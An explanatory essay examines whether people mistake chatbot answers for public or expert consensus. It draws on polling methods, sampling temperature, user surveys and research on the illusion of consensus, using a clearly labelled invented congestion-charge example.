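# Reading chatbot answers as public or expert consensus

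## What does it mean to read a chatbot answer as a consensus?

Reading a chatbot answer as a consensus means taking it for what most people think or what experts agree on. A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts by training on text until the model can write fluently. People ask chatbots all kinds of questions, including whether a policy is good, and some may read the replies as a consensus. Each reply is one text from one model, and it may differ from polls, expert surveys or consensus statements on the same question. Few researchers have measured this misreading directly.

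Suppose a city plans a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, and a resident asks a chatbot, "Is a congestion charge a good idea?" The answer is "Yes", followed by a mention of lighter traffic and cleaner air, a sentence about the cost to low-paid drivers, and a recommendation that the city spend the money on buses. The resident then tells a neighbour that "people think it's a good idea" or that "the experts are for it". The reply contained neither claim, and nobody had asked the city's residents or a transport economist.

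### Four readings of the same reply

The resident could take the reply for any of these:

- The model's own synthesis. The model composed an answer from its training and any web pages it fetched, without counting anyone's opinion. This is what the resident actually received.
- A report of public opinion. "Yes" would then mean that most people favour the charge, and a good poll could show whether that is true.
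- A report of expert agreement. "Yes" would mean that most people who study road pricing favour it. Here too there is something to check the reply against, though someone first has to decide who counts as an expert.
- A simulated poll, meaning survey-style percentages that come from a model prompted to answer as many different people would. Each imitation is a simulated respondent, and researchers also call a set of them a silicon sample. If the resident had asked what share of the city supports the charge and got "about 65%", the figure might come from such an exercise, from a real poll or from a guess. The number alone would not show which.

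If a chatbot finds a recent poll and gives the figures with a link, the resident has learned something about public opinion, because somebody did the counting and they can trace it. A documented consensus here means agreement that somebody established by a traceable procedure: a poll, a survey of experts, a systematic review (which gathers the research on a question under stated rules) or a formal consensus statement from a panel of specialists.

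Judges have already considered this question in *Ross v. United States* (2025), a D.C. Court of Appeals case. A woman appealed her conviction for animal cruelty after leaving her dog in a parked car on a 98-degree Fahrenheit day. Prosecutors argued that it was common knowledge that a dog would suffer there. The majority held that common knowledge could not fill the gaps in the evidence and reversed the conviction. Judge Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether a dog would suffer in those conditions and got a firm yes. Three law clerks ran the same query, and each got a differently worded yes.

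Even so, Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, because it can answer questions that few people could. It had correctly named niobium when asked for the forty-first element of the periodic table. The majority shared his doubt and asked ChatGPT about an earlier case, in which the court had found too little evidence that a ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT put the car's likely value between $3,000 and $5,000. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and ChatGPT answered that it depended on mileage, condition and the market.

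Deahl's niobium example shows that a correct chatbot answer isn't evidence that most people know it. The clerks' replies are weaker evidence than they seem, because four answers from one system don't represent four people's opinions.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot's model first learns from text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that has to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its early guesses are close to random. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's numbers until likely words such as "right" or "around" get high probabilities. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases". The model keeps the adjusted numbers but no record of who wrote what.

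Nobody assembled the training text as a sample of people. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They include text from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, along with material from partners, conversations with users of OpenAI's products, and synthetic text written by earlier models. Programs called crawlers automatically copied part of the material from the web between about March 2013 and May 2026, so it can include complaints about road pricing from both 2014 and this year. OpenAI also removed duplicates and filtered for quality and safety. A campaign group with 400 different web pages on congestion charges may supply 400 documents, while a bus passenger who has never written about the subject supplies none.

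A model fresh from this stage makes a poor assistant. OpenAI (2023) explained that when GPT-4, at that point in its training, was asked for a story about a princess, it would usually continue the sentence with something like "about a princess who loves horses" instead of writing the story. Post-training changes this by having people write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, then training the model further toward the answers they prefer. Anthropic describes a similar sequence for Claude Fable 5.1, with post-training toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and says that it engages workers to select preferred answers. A developer can tally these preferences, but the raters are choosing between pieces of writing and are not a sample of the public voting on an issue such as congestion charges. Their choices can also narrow the range of views that the model expresses.

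Retrieval, the fetching of web pages while the model answers, is optional. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says the chatbot may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers and may follow up with narrower ones. The user's approximate location and saved memories of earlier chats can shape those queries, so two neighbours who ask the same question may get answers from different pages. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. A search may find a good poll, but it may also find six opinion columns, and a summary of those is still a synthesis.

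The last step is sampling. At each point in the reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software picks one, repeating until the reply is complete. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers, and the resident saw one of them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples it produces under particular settings.

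None of these steps asks a set of people a question and adds up what they answer.

A chatbot's answer might still be called a consensus in a looser sense. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, describe the logic of language models as consensus "in the statistical sense", a central tendency across a body of text, and contrast it with agreement that people reach through argument. They note that an encyclopedia also compresses a field, but its entries have named contributors whom readers can challenge. A chatbot user cannot see which views were dominant or marginal in the training text, or what the developer filtered out.

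Lin would dispute part of this. Lin considers it a misconception that a model returns "the average of the internet", arguing that it learns many possible continuations, which vary with the context, and that bland replies usually come from product choices such as cautious settings. That seems right as a description of how models work, and it further weakens the case for reading a reply as consensus. If a different instruction or setting would have produced a different reply, the one the user sees is not even a reliable summary of the training text. Qadri and colleagues' point about what the user cannot see holds whether or not Lin is right.

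### How a poll and an expert survey count opinions

A probability poll starts with the people whose views it is meant to describe. According to the Colorado Sun (2024), high-quality pollsters often select people at random from a list of home addresses or telephone numbers. Other pollsters let anyone join a panel, which gives less assurance that the respondents resemble the population. According to a course on polling by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, interviewers then ask everyone the same questions in the same way and tally the answers.

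Some groups respond to polls more readily than others, so pollsters usually need to correct the raw tally by weighting the responses. Suppose half of a city's adults are under 45 but only 40% of the respondents are. Each younger respondent then counts as 1.25 people (50 divided by 40) and each older one as about 0.83 (50 divided by 60). The Pew Research Center adjusts its polls for age, sex, education, voter registration and party, among other things. Random selection also lets pollsters estimate how much their results may be off by chance. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin is roughly three percentage points either way, not counting other sources of error.

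An expert survey uses a list of specialists instead of a list of addresses. The organisers set a rule for who qualifies, such as everyone who has published on road pricing in the past ten years. They send everyone who qualifies the same question, then report how many replied and what they answered. Critics may dispute the rule, but they can see it and propose another.

That openness is much of what "documented" means. The Pew Research Center advises readers to check who ran or paid for a poll, how participants were recruited, how many there were, and whether the pollster discloses this information. The resident's "Yes" comes with none of it.

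### An invented example: the congestion charge in numbers

Every figure in this example is made up. A probability poll finds that 56% of the city's public favour the congestion charge. A survey of 20 transport experts finds 12 (60%) in favour. In one model's training text, 70% of the passages that take a side on the charge are favourable. Someone asks that model the question 100 times, in separate conversations, and it replies "yes" 97 times.

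| Quantity | Value | What somebody counted |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | 56% | Residents, selected at random |
| Expert support | 60% | Specialists who answered a survey |
| Favourable training text | 70% | Passages of writing |
| "Yes" replies | 97% | Repeated runs of one model |

All four numbers are above one half, so each could be described as "most". But they measure different things, and any one could change without the others changing. If three of the twelve experts in favour changed their minds, expert support would fall from 60% to 45%. If a scandal over the fee cut public support to 40% next month, a model that did not search the web would still answer "yes" at the same rate.

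The step from 70% to 97% may look odd, but the sampling settings can produce it alone. Suppose, to keep things simple, that training leaves the model with a 70% probability of starting its reply with "yes" and a 30% probability of "no". Many systems have a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes, and about 70 runs in 100 give "yes". At T = 0.25 the power is 4:

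0.7⁴ = 0.2401 and 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the share of "yes" is 0.2401 / (0.2401 + 0.0081) ≈ 97%.

If the software always picked the likelier word, the model would reply "yes" every time. Post-training can also make "yes" more frequent, and neither effect reflects a change in opinion in the city.

Now suppose the resident learns about the 100 runs and concludes that 97% of the public support the charge. The poll found 56%, so the resident is wrong by 41 percentage points. The error is easy to miss because the conclusion gets the majority right, but a council relying on it would expect 3% of its voters to object, rather than 44%. Even ten thousand runs would not correct the error, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often this model, with this wording and these settings, replies "yes".

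Some researchers openly read a model's probabilities as shares of a population. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) treat a 90% probability of "yes" as if 90% of a simulated population agreed. They then compare the result with real people's answers, which the resident did not do.

To judge such estimates over many questions, researchers often use the mean absolute error: the average size, in percentage points, of the gap between the estimated share and the measured one. For n questions, with estimates e and measurements m,

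mean absolute error = (|e₁ − m₁| + |e₂ − m₂| + … + |eₙ − mₙ|) / n.

For the congestion charge alone, the mean absolute error is |97 − 56| = 41 points. Suppose the resident also uses chatbot answers to estimate 90% support for lower speed limits near schools, where a poll finds 84%, and 12% support for a new parking fee, where a poll finds 25%. The gaps are 41, 6 and 13 points, and their mean is 20. The vertical bars in the formula remove the minus signs. Without them, the third gap would be −13 and the mean would be about 11 points, making the estimates look more accurate than they were. A mean absolute error of 20 still doesn't show that one estimate was nearly right and another was off by 41 points.

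### Beliefs about what other people believe

The resident is mistaken about what other people think of the congestion charge. A belief about what other people believe is a second-order belief, and it can differ from the holder's own view: someone may dislike the charge and still think that most of the neighbours want it. Nguyen and colleagues separate the two by asking respondents whether they agree with each statement and whether most other people would. A chatbot's "yes" could change the resident's answer to the second question without changing the answer to the first.

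Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people misjudge what most others privately think. In the invented city, opponents of the charge might put up posters while supporters keep quiet, until most residents believe the supporters are a small minority, when in fact they are 56%. The council might then drop a plan that most of its voters want, and supporters might go along because each expects to be outnumbered.

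A resident who believes support is at 97% has a mistaken second-order belief, but one person's error is not pluralistic ignorance. It would become part of pluralistic ignorance if a large part of the city consulted the same model and drew the same conclusion. Residents would then overestimate a real majority rather than overlook it, and opponents, though far from rare, might think they were almost alone. This possibility follows from the definitions, but whether and how often it happens would have to be measured.

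### What a documented consensus can establish

Suppose the resident finds the poll and the expert survey and quotes both correctly. The resident then knows what each group thought on a certain date, in answer to a certain wording, but not whether either group was right.

The majority in *Ross* urged caution about common sense because "what we believe to be true may not be so." The judges cited a claim on a government web page that air directly under trees can be up to 25 degrees cooler than air above nearby blacktop, although most people would assume that a car on a 98-degree day must be dangerously hot inside. They also cited a kennel club's claim that the double coats of many dogs help to keep them cool, although most people would assume that thick fur makes heat worse. The judges vouched for neither claim. They were arguing that a widely shared assumption can be wrong on the facts of a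 case, and that the purpose of a trial is to find out whether it is.

Agreement is still evidence, and sometimes strong evidence. It is stronger when the people who agree know the subject and reached their views separately. If the 12 favourable experts all rely on one traffic study, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the study, and a flaw in it would mislead them all.

Calling a policy "good" also mixes facts with values. Experts on road pricing can estimate how many cars a charge would keep out of the city centre, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a shorter bus journey against the daily fee a cleaner would pay to drive to a night shift. If a survey includes only the question of whether they "favour" the charge, each expert's single answer combines both judgements.

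## What do users think a chatbot answer is?

The resident who heard "yes" from a chatbot and told a neighbour that "people think it's a good idea" is a made-up example. Whether real users make the same inference depends partly on what they think a chatbot does when it answers. Surveys and interviews suggest that many users think it looks the answer up or neutrally summarises many sources. No published survey seems to have asked whether they take the answer to be majority or expert opinion.

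### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. Of those users, 86% (42% of all adults) used them to search for information, but only 27% (13% of all adults) said they used them to get news.

The share of people who get news from chatbots depends heavily on how the question is asked. In August 2026, Pew offered "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never" instead of yes and no. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% said "rarely", so 35% got news this way at least occasionally. The equivalent total in 2025 was already 25%, so growth since February can't explain most of the gap between February's 13% and August's 35%. Across the countries covered by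 the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7%, and 1% call AI their main source.

Far more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Search engines now often place a short AI summary above or beside the ordinary results. Eddy (2026) found in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that part of the rise may be people noticing them more. Someone who searches for "congestion charge good idea" may get an AI summary without having chosen to use AI.

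Fewer people use chatbots for voting questions, at least in the United States. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults told Pew in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, that they were using chatbots for information about them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a higher figure from a May poll, in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but that poll covered a different population and asked about intentions. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, gives Pew's breakdown of the 8%: 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked the accuracy of something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote.

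A British survey found more political use. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, questioned 2,499 eligible voters in the days after the July 2024 general election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had researched current affairs or political issues with them before the vote, or about 13% of the whole sample. But when respondents named their sources of political information, only 9% included chatbots, so 13% is best read as an upper estimate. "Current affairs" is also broader than the subject of Pew's question, which was one set of elections.

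### Looking up the answer

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of the poll's full public dataset, reports what respondents thought an AI system does when it responds to a prompt. The largest group, 45%, said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, which was the most accurate option. A further 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

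Regular users did no better. Among them, 44% chose the database and 27% the next-word description, and the one-point differences are well inside the poll's 3.2-point margin of error. Using a chatbot every week evidently doesn't teach people how it produces its replies. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time, so 28% is a poor result.

The database answer is less wrong than it would have been a few years ago, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. A respondent who had seen a chatbot list the pages it was visiting could reasonably have chosen "looking up". The option is still inaccurate, because it described an exact answer stored in a database, and chatbots synthesize their replies even when they retrieve information.

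Believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database does little harm when the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" But "Is a congestion charge a good idea?" has no exact answer to look up, and a user with this belief may think that somebody has already settled on "yes". That would be closer to reading the reply as expert agreement than as public opinion. The poll did not test this, since it covered prompts in general rather than questions of opinion.

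Even if users know that the model predicts likely words, which is the right answer in the poll, they might still reason from this that the likeliest answer is the most common opinion. Lin calls this "average of the internet" view a misconception.

A second question was about how AI systems learn to write. The accurate option, reading huge amounts of text, was chosen by 39%, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last group does imagine many humans behind the replies, but thinks they wrote stored answers rather than gave their opinions.

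### Neutral aggregators

Interviews show more of users' reasoning. In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news at least somewhat closely. The interviewees shared their screens, thought aloud while using a chatbot and went back through old conversations (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *Action, Ease & Personalization*).

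Many of the Indian interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* saw chatbots as neutral aggregators. One called them "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Others believed that chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube" to give a complete picture. One used Perplexity, an AI search service, to avoid the "one-sided opinions" of officials and news channels.

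Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues write that several US interviewees found chatbots unbiased because the answers draw on several news outlets with different points of view. One interviewee thought that chatbots could not give biased information because they "don't have an opinion". CNTI points out that many of the Indian interviewees had turned to chatbots to escape mainstream media bias without fully recognising that models learn largely from what those media publish.

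Most interviewees in both countries treated visible sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened them every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Users reported checking more often in the Reuters Institute's survey. Across 27 countries, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, but only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% amounts to nearly half of those users. The institute cautions that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. CNTI's findings are more convincing on this point because its researchers watched what people did, though they studied far fewer people. Establishing whether citations change how people read an answer requires experiments.

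Only one of the 53 interviewees, an American, asked how a chatbot weights its sources: "what percentage of the output are you deriving from each of these sources?" They suspected a mix of 70% Fox News against CNN, two rival US news networks, and wanted something nearer to 50/50. Anyone treating an answer as a count of opinion would first have to ask the same question. No such percentage exists in any simple sense, because the linked pages are only part of what shapes a chatbot's reply.

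Other interviewees distrusted chatbots. At least one called them a "black box" and worried that they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. According to CNTI, some interviewees feared bias in chatbots while others thought them less biased than other sources, and neither group knew much about how the systems work. When interviewees checked an answer, they most often compared it with a second chatbot's.

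The CNTI interviews are good evidence that these beliefs exist and of the reasons people give for them, but they don't show how common any of the beliefs is. CNTI recruited regular users who follow the news, chose them for variety, and gave no percentages because the method can't support them. If 20 of the 53 participants had called chatbots neutral, that would not mean 38% of users think so.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a smaller study of a chatbot built to help voters compare parties, found the same attitude. Interviewees called the chatbot's output plausible and neutral, and none could recall it being false or biased. They had taken its recommendations at face value until they were reminded that it could be inaccurate. In the accompanying survey, 56.1% of participants gave it 6 or 7 out of 7 for presenting the various perspectives accurately. This particular chatbot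 may have been balanced, since it was designed to set out several parties' positions.

### How far users trust the answers

In the UK election survey, Luettgau and colleagues found that 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information saw them as politically neutral, while 38% saw a partisan bias. Most also found them accurate (87%) and useful (89%). These respondents had chosen to ask a chatbot about politics, so the rest of the public may well be more sceptical.

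The same researchers then ran randomised trials with a total of 2,858 people, who researched topics such as immigration and climate change. In the first trial, some used a chatbot and others a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. The trials measured participants' own political beliefs and their trust in institutions, but not what they thought other people believed, so they don't show whether chatbots change how people perceive consensus.

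General trust in chatbots is moderate. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked how far they trusted various sources on six topics, with each person answering for two. On public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, between 63% and 70% trusted information from chatbots at least somewhat. Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more on most topics, and newspapers, television and social media less. These figures may overstate trust among the wider public. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region but came from an online research panel, and 93% of respondents had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that 58% of the public had.

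Americans are less trusting. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, which reports a survey from August 2025, found that 53% of those who had seen such summaries had at least some trust in them and only 6% trusted them a lot. Haner found a year later that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots think they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them, or using them may increase trust, and a single survey can't separate the two.

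### Why an aggregator is not a consensus

None of these surveys asked users whether they take a chatbot's answer for what most people think or what experts agree on. A direct test would show respondents a chatbot's reply about, say, a congestion charge and ask whether they think it gives the view of most people, the view of most experts, the system's own answer or something else. It could also ask, before and after they read the reply, what share of the public they think supports the charge. That would detect changes in their beliefs about public opinion that they might not notice.

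The idea of a "neutral aggregator" is the closest the existing evidence comes to a belief that chatbot answers show a consensus. Someone who holds it thinks that an answer draws on many sources and that nobody skewed the mix. To read the answer as a consensus, the user must also assume that the sources represent people in proportion to their numbers, and that the answer gives the view most of those people share. CNTI does not report interviewees making either assumption.

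The American who wanted a 50/50 mix was asking for balance, which is different again. Suppose 80% of a city supports a congestion charge, and a chatbot draws equally on two opposed outlets and gives each side a paragraph. A reader who trusts the mixture might conclude that the city is evenly split. Presenting lopsided opinion as evenly divided is called false balance. So readers who believe a chatbot is a neutral aggregator could underestimate agreement as well as overestimate it, depending on how the answer reads.

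"Neutral" can also describe a judge, such as a football referee, whom nobody expects to report what the crowd thinks. The people who asked chatbots to check election claims seem to have wanted a judge of this kind, as do the 33% of chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute's survey who had asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable. A similar share, 35%, gave compiling stories from different outlets as a reason for using one, which is closer to aggregation. A person who treats the chatbot as a referee may give its answer too much weight without believing anything about what the majority thinks.

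### The "illusion of neutrality and consensus"

Bertina and Shakeri (2026) describe the misreading most explicitly in *Irresponsible Counselors*, a conceptual article about people who turn to chatbots for advice. They argue that users are under an "illusion of neutrality and consensus". People already tend to see AI systems as more objective than humans, and chatbots strengthen that impression by using an encyclopedic tone, mentioning "studies" and framing replies as summaries of existing views. Chatbots also lack the visible race, gender and class of a human adviser. Users can therefore easily take the advice as "neutral reason" or "the scientific consensus", although the model is reproducing patterns in text along with the biases of its data and design. They fear that users will then treat the advice as uncontroversial and become less alert to disagreement.

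The part about neutrality has reasonable support. The studies that Bertina and Shakeri cite mostly concern other settings, such as medical decision support and consumer recommendations, but the UK election survey asked about chatbots and politics, and a majority saw no bias. People in the CNTI interviews also reasoned much as the article describes. Still, 38% of the political users in the UK survey did see bias, so the illusion is far from universal. The evidence on style is weaker. Interviewees in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* said they trusted the chatbot partly for its professional tone, but that doesn't show how much they would have trusted the same content in a different tone.

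The article doesn't measure whether users believe chatbot answers represent a consensus, and the UK trust survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. If people took chatbot answers to be the agreed view of experts, they should trust the answers about as much as they trust experts, but Enock and Margetts found that people trust experts more on most topics. This isn't decisive, because users might see the chatbot as a fallible reporter of expert opinion, as many people see a newspaper's science page, and trust it less for that reason.

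Bertina and Shakeri are right that many moral and political questions have no single neutral position. But a chatbot's answer to a factual question may match a documented consensus, and a user who takes it for expert agreement is then correct, even if only by luck. So whether reading an answer as consensus is an illusion depends on both the question and the answer.

Believing that a chatbot is neutral could also affect users who don't think its answers reflect a consensus. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda with a section on "manufactured consensus", warns that a tool people regard as neutral can influence them in ways they don't notice. It describes research from 2025 in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so were less resistant to views they disagreed with. The research also found early signs that this could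 reduce hostility between opposing groups, so the effect may not be purely harmful.

Only 6% of Americans who had seen AI summaries trusted them a lot, which is evidence against the fear that users will treat answers as beyond dispute. But CNTI's interviewees kept using chatbots after getting wrong answers, and they mostly checked a reply when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already thought. A resident who already favoured the congestion charge would have little reason to check an answer that supported it.

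## Why does apparent agreement persuade, and do chatbots supply it?

Agreement persuades people because it is usually good evidence, at least when those who agree reached their views separately. But people are also swayed by agreement that comes from a single source, and chatbots can supply a lot of it. Someone who asks four chatbots about a congestion charge and gets similar answers may think the question is settled. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the four answers may be little better evidence than one.

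### When agreement is evidence

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with a right answer. As Kohli (2026) explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it assumes that each voter is right more often than chance and votes independently. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and with enough voters a correct majority is almost certain.

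Suppose the resident wants to know whether a congestion charge reduced traffic in another city, and each adviser is right about such questions 70% of the time. With three independent advisers, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. With nine independent advisers, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

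The theorem needs both conditions. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time, so asking more people makes a wrong answer more likely. If nine advisers all repeat one newspaper article that has a 70% chance of being right, their majority also has a 70% chance.

Advisers can know each other and still be independent in this sense, as long as a mistake by one doesn't make another more likely to be wrong on the same question.

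### The effective number of sources

Most advisers fall somewhere between full independence and copying. Researchers measure this with the correlation between their errors, written r. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the advisers are always wrong on the same questions. For n sources with an average correlation of r,

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey statistics. If each of n independent measurements has variance V, their average has variance V/n. If the measurements are positively correlated, with an average correlation of r between pairs, their average has a larger variance, V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have that same variance.

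With r = 0.6, four chatbots' answers carry roughly as much information as 1.4 independent ones, since 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4. Asking more chatbots adds little. Ten are equivalent to about 1.6 independent answers, and no number of chatbots can exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4%. The second chatbot is then a poor check on the first, because when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 64% of the time.

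Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The number also describes errors, so it only makes sense for questions with a right answer, such as whether the charge reduced traffic.

### Do people notice a shared source?

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people give less weight to agreement when it comes from one source. In their first experiment, 240 American adults read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, each citing a different expert. Another group read the same five articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they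 agreed that the economy would improve.

Articles citing four different experts raised agreement by 15 points over the comparison group. Those citing one expert four times raised it by 13 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants could generally recognise which experts the articles had cited, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

Readers may have assumed that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials, so Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with essays about a Swedish tax policy by students with no expertise. The gains were 12 points for different sources and 11 for a repeated one. In a third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating, and the gains were 14 and 11 points.

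A fourth experiment first asked participants whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or all cited the same one. Half chose different sources. In that half, articles citing different sources later raised agreement by 20 points, and articles citing the same source raised it by 14. The gap was not statistically significant, but the comparison involved only about 80 people, so they may well have discounted the repeated source a little.

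The last experiment had the opposite result. The articles were about whether a bear had appeared on a high school campus, and the sources were students who said they had or hadn't seen it. Several witnesses raised belief by 23 points, but a single witness cited in four articles raised it by only 4. People can evidently discount a shared source when it is obvious that only one person was in a position to know. That is much less obvious with a forecast about the economy or the effects of a congestion charge.

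Later work found that the illusion has limits. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues noted that earlier studies usually showed people only three or four supporting claims. In their first experiment, 132 people read invented social media posts about genetically modified crops. They saw one post on each side, then nine more supportive posts in batches of three. Some participants saw a new expert in every supportive post, and others saw the same expert each time. Confidence rose in both groups after the first batch, then kept rising among those who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts that opposed the crops, found a similar pattern.

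People do notice repetition if there is enough of it. But a resident who compares three or four chatbots is still in the range where one repeated expert persuaded people about as much as several different experts did.

People also differ in whether they respond to where agreement comes from. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) had 75 participants rate 60 claims before and after reading four posts about each. Almost everyone was more persuaded when all four posts agreed than when they split two against two, but only about a third responded to whether the posts shared a source. Of that third, three-quarters found different sources more convincing, and the rest found a shared source more convincing. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, which used a similar design with 78 American adults, and *Social influence and informational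 independence*, which had 200 participants, also found that most people did not respond to whether sources were shared.

Alister and colleagues found that agreement had the most effect on claims with a factual answer, such as whether scientists had discovered a new species of jellyfish. But it also shifted people's views on matters of preference, such as whether flying is a better superpower than invisibility. A question like "Is a congestion charge a good idea?" is partly about facts and partly about preference.

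Preferring a shared source can be reasonable. Alister and colleagues point out that if four people each read a report and decide it is worth passing on, that is some evidence that the report is good. This defence is weaker for chatbots because two models trained on the same web pages have not each judged those pages worth repeating, although their developers do filter training text for quality.

The articles and posts in these experiments named their sources, so participants could see that four of the pieces relied on the same expert. Chatbot users often lack that information. Two chatbots can give similar answers because they learned from the same text, and users won't learn this from either answer. If people give shared sources too much weight even when the sources are named, they will probably do no better with chatbots.

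### When one voice sounds like many

Yousif and colleagues measured how strongly people believed a claim, but not what they thought other people believed. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) measured this second kind of belief in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. They told 177 students that five New Jersey homeowners had discussed whether the state should preserve open land. Some students read three supportive comments from three homeowners, some read the same three comments from one homeowner, and some read a single comment. The students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

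Students who read one comment estimated 57% on average. Three comments from one man raised the estimate to 66%, and three comments from three men raised it to 72%. The result was the same among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so it did not depend on mistaking one speaker for several.

Weaver and colleagues write that across their studies, one person saying something three times was on average 90% as influential as three people. They seem to have compared the estimates themselves, since the repeated speaker's 66% is about 91% of the three speakers' 72%. But a single comment already produced an estimate of 57%. The repeated speaker added 9 points to that and the three speakers added 15, so repetition had about 60% of the effect. In another of their experiments, on whether a company should hire an outside chief executive, the repeated speaker had at least as much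 effect as three people.

Their explanation is that a familiar opinion seems common because people usually hear an opinion often when many people hold it. That inference is generally sensible, but it fails when one person keeps repeating the same opinion.

Knowing what a group thinks offers some protection against mistaking one member's repeated opinion for a widely shared one. When students read about a little-known political party, one member's repeated calls for a more moderate position raised their estimate of support for that position within the party from 43% to 63%. Repetition had no such effect when the party was the Republicans, whose views the students already knew. But the protection may not last. At Princeton University, where the prevailing view was against opening professional schools, students at first ignored one fellow student's repeated arguments for them. Repetition did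 raise estimates of support among those who spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article before answering.

This may apply to a resident who asks the same chatbot about the congestion charge several times in a month, because a single model tends to repeat one view. If it gives similar praise each time, the resident might come to think the charge is popular, even after seeing a poll that put support at 56%. But Weaver and colleagues used comments from people, and readers may treat a computer's repeated comments differently.

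Impressions of what others think can also change what people believe. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 20,477 people on how social cues, such as the number of "likes" on a post, affect judgements of misinformation. The cues affected judgements only when they changed people's impression of the wider consensus.

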